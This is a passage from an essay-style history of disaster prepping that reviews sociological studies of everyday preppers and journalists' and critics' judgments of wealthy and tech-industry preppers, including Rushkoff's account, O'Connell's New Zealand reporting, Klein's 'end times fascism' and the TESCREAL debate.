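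European researchers have found more everyday fears. Campbell and colleagues describe prepping as a response to a sense of permanent crisis, a general anxiety with no single cause. Barker's interviewees often began prepping after losing a job, falling ill or running short of money. Liam, a former car factory worker, kept barrels of rice, flour and pasta in a bedroom and estimated that they would feed his family for six months. When Barker interviewed him, he was unemployed and relying on the food. James, who had a serious medical condition, said he had been preparing for his "own neurological holocaust". Barker argues that preppers like these draw attention to a real weakness, since everyone depends on public services and infrastructure that protect some people better than others.

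Liam's case is persuasive because his supplies were useful without any national disaster. But hardship alone cannot explain prepping, since many people lose their jobs without stockpiling food. *Foreshadowing consumer resilience* (Kerrane, 2025) studies British mothers who stored supplies as part of looking after their families in a "permacrisis". Their preparations, like Liam's, were much closer to ordinary housekeeping than to waiting for the apocalypse.

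Few of the technology workers in this history had troubles like Liam's, and a founder who loses a company does not need a six-month supply of pasta. Haroon Choudery comes closer, since he was trying to save money before AI made work like his irrelevant. The chief executive who worried that food deliveries depended on GPS shared another of the British preppers' concerns, relying on systems they could not repair themselves.

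### Anxiety and common sense

Psychologists have given prepping a less flattering explanation. Smith and Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 384 people online. Those who scored higher on prepping tended to have more anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, difficulty tolerating uncertainty and traditionally masculine traits. How close or vulnerable people were to the virus made no significant difference. Seeing others panic-buy helped explain why men stockpiled more than women. Smith and Thomas also cite an earlier study that linked prepping beliefs to paranoia, cynicism and belief in conspiracies.

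These results are weak evidence about committed preppers, because the average participant was 24 and the researchers recruited through social media and a scheme for psychology students. Even if anxious people do prepare more, they may be right about the danger. For example, it was sensible to buy food in February 2020, even for someone who did so out of nervousness.

After reviewing 270 newspaper articles and three documentaries, Barker concluded that portraying preppers as mad is politically useful because it makes the failures they complain about easier to ignore. Governments urge citizens to pack an emergency bag, but newspapers mock people who decide for themselves which dangers to take seriously. Barker's explanation may be true, but it does not show that preppers judge risks well.

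Interviews can also mislead, because preppers know the stereotype and have a reason to sound sensible. One prepper asked Mills whether he seemed "paranoid or crazy". Campbell and colleagues describe appeals to common sense as one way preppers make their hobby respectable. The supplies Mills saw are therefore better evidence than what their owners told him, and they were as modest as the owners claimed.

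Other researchers describe prepping as a way to manage feelings, rather than as an illness or a rational calculation. Ford (2020), in *Emotional Landscapes of Risk*, found that American preppers and homesteaders used self-sufficiency to manage their discomfort about living in a risky society. *The prepper movement*, a page by the museum mudac, cites the social scientist Mischa Luy for a similar idea, that preparing gives people a sense of control. It also says preppers firmly believe that society will inevitably collapse, a claim Mills tested and rejected for his sample.

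Reid Hoffman said much the same as Ford when he called a hideaway a "safety blanket". Feeling calmer is a real benefit, which ordinary insurance also provides. But an owner who feels safe may stop asking whether the shelter would work.

The survey's finding about panic buying cannot explain why the first rationalists stored food, since few Americans were panic-buying in mid-February 2020. Imitation mattered more for people who stocked up later, such as the reader who did so because of Jacob Falkovich's post. No known survey has measured the anxiety of rationalists or AI researchers who prepare, so nobody can say whether they are more or less anxious than colleagues who don't.

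### Whether preppers help each other

Campbell and colleagues found that European preppers wanted to depend less on markets but did not aspire to a more communal life. Barker found British camps sociable, with people trading equipment, teaching skills and admiring each other's handmade tools. Liam had twice given his stored food to colleagues who lost their jobs. According to Sapiens, the anthropologist who joined a St. Louis group in 2008 studied about 50 Midwestern preppers over three years and found that they were looking for ways to make their communities more resilient.

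In *Bracing for the Apocalypse*, Bounds found that New York preppers differed by class. Most of the preppers in the book are people of color, and according to Wilson's review, the working-class ones stocked their closets knowing that friends and relatives might need help. Rich preppers concentrated on protecting their wealth, and had purpose-built safe rooms and second homes to escape to. Poorer ones had adapted closets, tents and a plan.

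People can also care for their families in ways that divide them from their neighbors. The University of Liverpool's *The dark side of preparing for disaster* describes mothers who stockpiled before Britain left the European Union and considered unprepared parents lazy and feckless. Some of the mothers expected to have to decide whom they would refuse to help.

Researchers were still finding both patterns in 2026. Harms and Barker organized a conference panel on prepping that July, and one speaker's research described Czech and Slovak preppers building solidarity online. Another speaker had studied conservative preppers, mainly in Arizona, who looked forward to a collapse as revenge on a liberal order they saw as corrupt and expected prepared people to be in charge afterward. By contrast, Craig, one of Barker's interviewees, said it is a misconception that British preppers would be happy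 if disaster struck.

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers find people. Researchers who meet preppers at a camp will find them sociable, because people who prepare entirely alone won't be there. People who enjoy each other's company now can also still plan to keep others out during a disaster.

Technology workers also did both. Osnos's executives exchanged advice in private groups and arranged seats on planes, which fits Bounds's account of the rich. LessWrong members published their advice for anyone to read. Wealth makes it easier to leave other people behind, but wealthier people don't always do so. Yourdon could afford to move his family to New Mexico, yet felt responsible for his neighbors there.

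### Prepping as politics and as shopping

Political scientists Kirsch and Ray argue in *Be Prepared* (2024) that prepping is part of American institutions and not a fringe habit. They trace it from the Boy Scouts through the Cold War. On KPFA's radio program *Preparing for Disaster*, Ray said that political leaders have encouraged Americans to prepare as individuals and look to the market for solutions.

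*Doomsday Prepping as Prophecy, Predestination, and Media Spectacle* (Kirsch, 2023) calls this "bunkerization", a term that covers everything from storing food to living in a missile silo. Kirsch argues that as the state withdraws, each household must buy its own protection. That is sensible for someone with no alternative, but private purchases cannot deal with a threat like climate change, and a person busy fortifying a home may stop thinking about what people could do together. Kirsch also thinks that preppers want above all to be right, while Mitchell concluded the opposite. Mitchell's view has better support on this point because it rests on years among survivalists, whereas Kirsch's essay is mainly political theory.

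The history only partly fits the idea of a retreating state. President Kennedy asked families to think about insurance, but he also requested public money for shared shelters. In 2025 the European Commission adopted a strategy that includes guidance for households on managing alone for at least 72 hours, as Birka and Klavins describe. This guidance could be a way to shift responsibility onto citizens, but it could also free rescuers to help people who cannot manage alone, if governments keep paying for the rescuers. Because Kirsch's term applies to both a family with three days of water and the owner of a silo apartment, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

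Researchers also disagree about party politics. A second paper by Mills, on American prepping, the far right and the Obama presidency, challenges the idea that extreme right-wing views drive preppers, according to the University of Kent. Barker found that British preppers' attitudes were hard to classify. Gell (2025) wrote in the Guardian that liberals made up about 15 percent of American preppers and that their numbers were growing. Osnos had noticed the same change among technology executives after the 2016 election.

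If Kirsch is right that private protection replaces collective action, technology workers who prepare should be less politically active than equally worried colleagues who don't. No known study has compared the two groups. Several cases suggest otherwise. James Norris sells help with survival sanctuaries and also campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and Ulrik Horn hopes to give profits from bioshelters to biosecurity. Max Levchin raised an objection similar to Kirsch's when he asked his colleagues about the local homeless shelter.

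### What the samples leave out

Few people in these studies are known to have worked in technology. Campbell and colleagues list the occupations of their seven interviewees, who include a lawyer, a former merchant navy officer and one man in cyber security. The publisher of Mitchell's book says the professionals Mitchell met included engineers. Even if 5 percent of preppers worked in technology, a random sample the size of Mills's would on average include only about two technology workers, with a 14 percent chance of including none.

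Some of this neglect is deliberate. Trinity College Dublin's *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* cites Silicon Valley's rich and their New Zealand boltholes as an extreme example that gives the public the wrong idea of prepping. A writer for Griffith Review set out to find "non-billionaire people" and spent more than four years talking to them. Both were right to correct the stereotype, but as a result reporters have studied rich preppers more closely than scholars have. There is no known fieldwork on how technology workers prepare. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community spreads its ideas, not how its members prepare for catastrophe.

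The preppers whom Mills and Barker quote almost never give a probability. One of Mills's interviewees said only that the odds of a disaster in a person's lifetime were "actually not so slim". Rationalists often publish a number, which makes their reasoning easier to check, but they may still have decided to prepare before they calculated it. Falkovich had been buying supplies for about a week before he published his argument for doing so. He may have done the arithmetic before he started, or he may have been explaining a decision he had already made. A researcher who followed people from their first worry to their first purchase could find out whether the calculation came before the decision.

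These studies also barely cover people who fear their own industry. The closest parallel is *Climate futures*, a study of how scientists talk about climate change and collapse. One interviewee, a psychologist, had bought a house ten years earlier to prepare for a breakdown of society. Her family grew and pickled its own food. She expected, as Tappan's readers had, that people from the cities would come looking for it, and she planned to teach her two daughters to fight. Like Yourdon and the AI researcher called Henry, she was an educated professional who acted on an alarming forecast.

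But an AI researcher may be helping to build the thing they fear, unlike a psychologist who studies how people think about climate change. The AI researcher can resign, as Jacob Coxon did, or argue for slower development from inside the company. Liam had no such influence over the car factory that let him go. Someone doing fieldwork at an AI company could ask whether having a stocked retreat makes it easier for employees to stay in their jobs, and whether those who leave still feel they need one.

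## How journalists and critics have judged preparation by the rich

The sociologists mostly met people who kept a few months of food in a spare room. Journalists and political critics have written about a much smaller and richer group, and they usually ask whether its members are doing something wrong. They commonly complain that people with enough money and influence to help prevent a disaster are instead arranging to escape it.

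### The men who asked about their guards

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff based the best-known version of this complaint on a single conversation. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff (2022) describes a three-hour limousine ride into the desert to speak to some "ultra-wealthy stakeholders" about technology. His audience was five men from hedge funds and technology investing, at least two of them billionaires. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, and whether a shelter needed its own air supply. The chief executive of a brokerage, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker, asked how to keep authority over his security force after "the event", meaning whatever disaster caused society to collapse.

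The men spent the rest of the hour discussing with Rushkoff how to control their guards after a collapse. One had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on his signal, but he would have nothing to pay them with once even his cryptocurrency was worthless. The men considered combination locks on the food, disciplinary collars for the guards, and robots to replace them. Rushkoff told them to start treating the guards as friends now, and they rolled their eyes.

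He concluded that these men were making money in ways that damaged the world and hoped to make enough to protect themselves from the damage. He calls this calculation the "insulation equation" and compares it to building a car that can outrun its own exhaust. In his view, people who reason like this care more about keeping other people's suffering out of sight than about preventing it.

Rushkoff does not name the men, and his is the only account of the meeting, so nobody can check it against a second witness. Some details also change between his versions. The first, *Survival of the Richest* (2018), dates the meeting to the previous year, but in 2022 he wrote that he had posted an article about it before his flight home landed, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier date. The first version also puts his fee at about half his annual salary as a professor, while a German version, Blätter's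 *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025), puts it at a third. Such slips are common in stories that people tell for years and don't show that he made anything up.

Other writers then embellished the story. The Conversation's review, *Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the mindset*, described all five men as billionaires, and RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* described the disciplinary collars as shock collars.

Even if every detail of Rushkoff's account is accurate, a story about five financiers is weak evidence about people who write software or train AI. Investors may well contribute to some of the dangers the five feared, such as environmental collapse and social unrest, but they don't cause solar storms, so preparing for one is like buying ordinary insurance.

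The problem of the guards is real whether or not the meeting happened as Rushkoff describes it. A large compound needs staff, and after a collapse its owner would have nothing to offer them that they couldn't take. A family with a month of food in a closet doesn't have this problem, so the expensive preparation is in one respect more fragile.

Rushkoff's best evidence that rich preppers prefer escape to prevention is the experience of J.C. Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia. Cole was developing "safe haven" farms within three hours of New York. For $3 million, an investor would get a place in a guarded compound and a stake in a network of local farms, which Cole hoped would make food shortages less likely. He told Rushkoff that he worried less about gangs with guns than about a woman with a baby asking for food at the end of the driveway. Nobody had invested.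 Rushkoff thinks most billionaire preppers don't want to get along with farmers or pay for other people's food security. But investors could have turned Cole down simply because $3 million is a lot to put into an untested network of farms.

### New Zealand as empty land

The Irish writer Mark O'Connell went to New Zealand in late 2017 to see the land that Peter Thiel had bought. His Pulitzer Center article, *Why Silicon Valley Billionaires Are Prepping for the Apocalypse in New Zealand* (2018), became a chapter of his book *Notes from an Apocalypse*. He started from *The Sovereign Individual*, a book Thiel admired, in which a "cognitive elite" outgrows the nation-state. O'Connell's guide, the art critic Anthony Byrt, had found that the two men who wrote it were major shareholders in a group that bought a giant New Zealand sheep station in the mid-1990s. They had money at stake when they recommended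 the country to rich readers.

O'Connell's main argument came from Khylee Quince, a Māori legal scholar. She said any talk of New Zealand as a utopia was a "giant red flag", because colonists had used the same "language of emptiness and isolation" and had left out the people who already lived there. The first major colonial power that Māori dealt with was a private firm, the New Zealand Company, which sent expeditions in the 1820s and 1830s and planned to set up its own government. "Business got here first," Quince said. O'Connell came to see both the retreats and Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars as colonial fantasies about empty land.

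The comparison fits how Thiel and others talked and how easily he became a citizen. It fits later events less well, because the New Zealand Company planned a government, while Thiel could not get permission to build a lodge. O'Connell also found that Quince's view was unusual and that most New Zealanders, whom one political scientist compared to a cat having its tummy rubbed, were more flattered than troubled by Silicon Valley's interest.

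O'Connell found little sign of actual preparation. The only building on Thiel's lakeside land was a hay barn. An anonymous Queenstown professional told him that a bitcoin billionaire couple were building a gigantic bunker nearby, but O'Connell did not see it. Two property agents said that fear of the apocalypse was rarely why people bought, although they had their own reasons to play it down.

In a 2020 interview, O'Connell told the New Zealand journalist Braunias that he had had no "concrete evidence" of billionaires building bunkers in New Zealand. He said readers had responded as if to "a different piece" and decided that billionaires must know the end was coming. Longreads' *To Live and Die in Utopian New Zealand* (2018) recommended his article, commenting that capitalists like Thiel "want to buy their way out" of the damage they had done. But readers had not invented the idea, since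 O'Connell himself had written that Thiel bought the land "for purposes of post-collapse survival".

O'Connell wrote about an Auckland exhibition by the artist Simon Denny, which included a board game whose players buy land in New Zealand, move to artificial islands and finally colonize Mars. Thiel visited the exhibition in December 2017 and gave something like a reply, calling it "a work of phenomenal detail". He later told Denny that he was a little disturbed by how dark his ideas looked.

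O'Connell's book also covers a bunker complex in South Dakota, which he calls "a logical extension of the gated community", according to a review on Michigan Public (2020). The reviewer took his larger point to be that disasters will separate the rich from the poor. They often do, but RTÉ reports that joining a South Dakota bunker complex costs $55,000. A family could spend that much on a pickup truck, so many people who are not rich could afford to join.

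By the time of the interview, New Zealand had stopped its first wave of COVID-19, partly by closing its border. O'Connell and Braunias both took this as proof that a society defeats a pandemic together and not through individual preparation. But the closed border also made the country the kind of haven its foreign buyers had hoped for, if they were already there.

### Preparation as a bet against the future

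Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor made a broader political argument in "The rise of end times fascism", a 2025 essay in the Guardian. Klein explained it that May on Democracy Now!, an American news program. She said the fascists of the 1930s promised their followers a peaceful life after the struggle. Today's elites, she argued, understand that their economy is at war with life on Earth, but they keep extracting more from the planet and plan to be among the saved. In her account, billionaires hope that wealth will protect them, nationalists want to turn their countries into fortresses, and some Christians expect God to lift them to heaven.

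Klein cited as evidence investments in space travel, the vote by SpaceX workers to form their own city in Texas, and advertisements on Steve Bannon's show for gold and 90 days of ready-to-eat meals. She said these people were "actively betting against the future" and fueling the fires burning the world. In response, she proposed a very broad coalition of people who still believe in this world.

Klein conceded that this was a set of overlapping stories with a similar structure, not "a coherent agenda". The publisher's summary of the book that followed, Klein and Taylor's *End Times Fascism*, is less cautious, describing an alliance whose members "welcome a future of shocks, scarcity and collapse". The preachers and billionaires may tell similar stories, but someone who expects the Rapture and someone who wants to live on Mars have different plans and different reasons for them.

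The phrase about betting also blurs the difference between betting on a disaster and insuring against one. Someone who bets against a company makes money if it fails, while someone who insures a house still loses from a fire and hopes never to make a claim. Most founders' fortunes consist of shares that would be worthless after a collapse, so Mark Zuckerberg would lose far more from one than he would gain, even if he has a shelter under his ranch. Klein's description better fits the Arizona preppers who look forward to collapse as revenge.

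Klein's criticism is harder to dismiss when applied to people who build AI while saying that it may kill everyone. They do contribute to the danger they fear, but most say they want to avoid the catastrophe, and some have asked governments to slow them down.

### The claim that one ideology connects them

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people trying to build AGI and those who fear it belong to one tradition. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven sets of ideas. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI. Extropians and cosmists, whose views are nearly the same, want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. The last three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

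*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind the race to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. It also argues that nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. Torres adds in *TESCREAL* that the movement took shape in the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

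Torres's argument is mainly about why companies build AGI, but it bears on preparation because Torres also warns that people who expect a paradise with trillions of inhabitants may accept harm to those alive now. The plan for a bunker on Nauru, which would have saved mainly effective altruists, is the closest thing on record to what Torres fears.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts part of the argument. Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. A medieval peasant would see a similar likeness between Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will mean the deaths of people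 it could have saved. No one could guess from their shared assumptions alone that they are opponents.

Brennan also replies that large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive today and future generations. They fund the easiest opportunities to do good in several causes, even if they think one cause offers the most. Brennan adds that a person who believes AI may kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry even without caring about the far future.

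Effective altruists' spending mostly supports Brennan's view. They have funded bed nets against malaria and research on pandemics, which protect strangers, and nobody at their 2022 weekend on refuges volunteered to live in one. But Gebru and Torres are right that rationalists and effective altruists helped to start and fund the leading AI companies. Publicly known grants and job changes are enough to show this, without assuming a common creed.

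The bundle looked even less united in November 2026, when Torres and the president of MIRI signed the same statement against Anthropic.

### Whether a retreat weakens the will to prevent disaster

Rushkoff thinks havens replace prevention, and Janne Korhonen, the Finnish researcher who studied refuges, feared the same. Insurers have long known that people may take less care once they have cover, which economists call moral hazard. A fire insurer can require smoke alarms, but nobody requires the owner of a retreat to help prevent nuclear war. Rushkoff's evidence is the meeting and Cole's lack of investors, but neither shows whether people with retreats do less to prevent catastrophe than similar people without them.

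To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a retreat cuts its owner's chance of dying in a collapse from 50 to 20 percent. The owner's selfish reason to prevent a collapse is proportional to the loss they expect from one.

| Person | Expected loss without a retreat | Expected loss with a retreat | Fall in selfish reason to prevent a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values own life at $10 million, has no savings | $5 million | $2 million | 60% |
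| Values own life at $10 billion, would also lose $10 billion in shares | $15 billion | $12 billion | 20% |

The retreat weakens the billionaire's motive less than the other person's, because a bunker cannot save a fortune in shares. The critics would be right to worry more about a billionaire who expected to keep the money, perhaps in land and gold, because that billionaire's motive would also fall by 60 percent.

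Terry Gross told Evan Osnos on Fresh Air in 2017 that the very rich could afford to support the institutions whose failure they feared. Osnos answered that Max Levchin made the same argument, and that survivalism was one of the things that bothered Levchin most about Silicon Valley. Levchin asked his colleagues about the homeless shelter, and also what they had done about the causes of social tension. He objected as a member of the group that Rushkoff describes as having a single mindset.

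Levchin's question is a good test of how seriously someone takes a danger, but it doesn't show that the money spent on the retreat would otherwise have gone to the shelter. RTÉ points out that even Zuckerberg's whole Hawaiian estate is a smaller expense for him than a garden shed is for an ordinary person. If retreats take anything away from prevention, it is probably their owners' attention rather than their money.

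Thiel bought land abroad and was also an early donor to AI safety research, so one person can do both. His foundation has since stopped giving to MIRI, but there is no evidence that the land purchase influenced this. American foundations have to disclose their grants, so a researcher could check whether other owners gave less after buying land abroad.

Distrust of government may also be a cause of preparation rather than a result of it. *Bunkern har blivit en amerikansk elitmarkör* (Larsson, 2026), an article for a Swedish free-market think tank, treats the bunker as a sign that the American social contract is dissolving. Osnos similarly told Gross that several survivalists had lost faith in the government after Hurricane Katrina and decided to protect themselves. If distrust comes first, these people might have done just as little for public institutions even if they had no bunkers.

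### How the coverage changed

Journalists have returned to this subject repeatedly since 2017, but most of their articles rely on the same few people.

| | 2017–2018 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reporting | Osnos's interviews; documents on Thiel's citizenship | Ilya Sutskever's remark about a bunker; Rob Price's interviews with people expecting AGI | Anthropic researchers' warnings; reports that some of their colleagues were looking for land |
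| Older cases retold | Sam Altman's supplies (2016) | Altman, Thiel and Zuckerberg | Altman, Zuckerberg and Reid Hoffman's guess about billionaires |
| Danger stressed most | Political breakdown and unrest | AGI | AI that escapes its makers' control |
| Usual judgment | The rich are abandoning everyone else | The builders of AI are paranoid or hypocritical | The builders are hypocrites, are advertising, or are right |

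In 2017 coverage, AI came up mainly as a cause of unemployment and anger. In October 2025, Harrison Dupré wrote that AI had made billionaires "more paranoid than ever". The article's examples were Altman's list, Thiel's citizenship, Zuckerberg's shelter and Sutskever's remark. All dated from 2023 or earlier, so they could not show that anyone had become more worried in 2025. The article also presented Altman's guns and gold as supplies for an "AI-inflicted armageddon", although the first fear he had listed was an engineered virus.

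Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) summarizes an article from the German magazine Spiegel about "AI princes" who prepare for disasters, including ones their own technology might cause. It reports that some build underground shelters and others buy weapons, medicine and radiation protection. Altman had named nearly the same supplies ten years earlier, so the summary may be presenting an old list as current.

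Reporters had practical reasons to concentrate on billionaires, who own large estates and leave planning documents. An engineer with a respirator and two weeks of food is harder to find and makes a duller story. Price's interviews and the 2026 reports about Anthropic's staff are among the few exceptions. The gap in wealth between the two groups is also shrinking, so reporters who cover only famous people will miss some of the preparation by the rich. d'Ancona (2026) reports in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* that the company's stock market debut left about 600 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each on paper. Any of them could soon afford land like Thiel's.

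Journalists also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear. RTÉ asked whether the ultra-wealthy "know something we don't", and O'Connell's readers had assumed that they do. Whether they do depends on the danger. An AI researcher may know about unreleased models, but a hedge fund manager has no private knowledge of earthquakes or viruses, and a purchase shows only that the buyer is worried.

Other writers have called the warnings marketing. That could explain public statements, but it does little to explain why an owner would try to keep a retreat secret.

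The most common charge is hypocrisy. Harrison Dupré ended by assuring readers that the billionaires behind the AI race would have what they needed to survive the consequences of their own actions. Last month, d'Ancona called Anthropic's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". But the charge doesn't fit Altman, who talked openly about both his fear of AI and his land in Big Sur, because a hypocrite hides or denies what he really thinks. A better complaint, which Harrison Dupré comes close to making, is that a person who builds something that might kill millions is risking other people's lives, whether or not he has a retreat.
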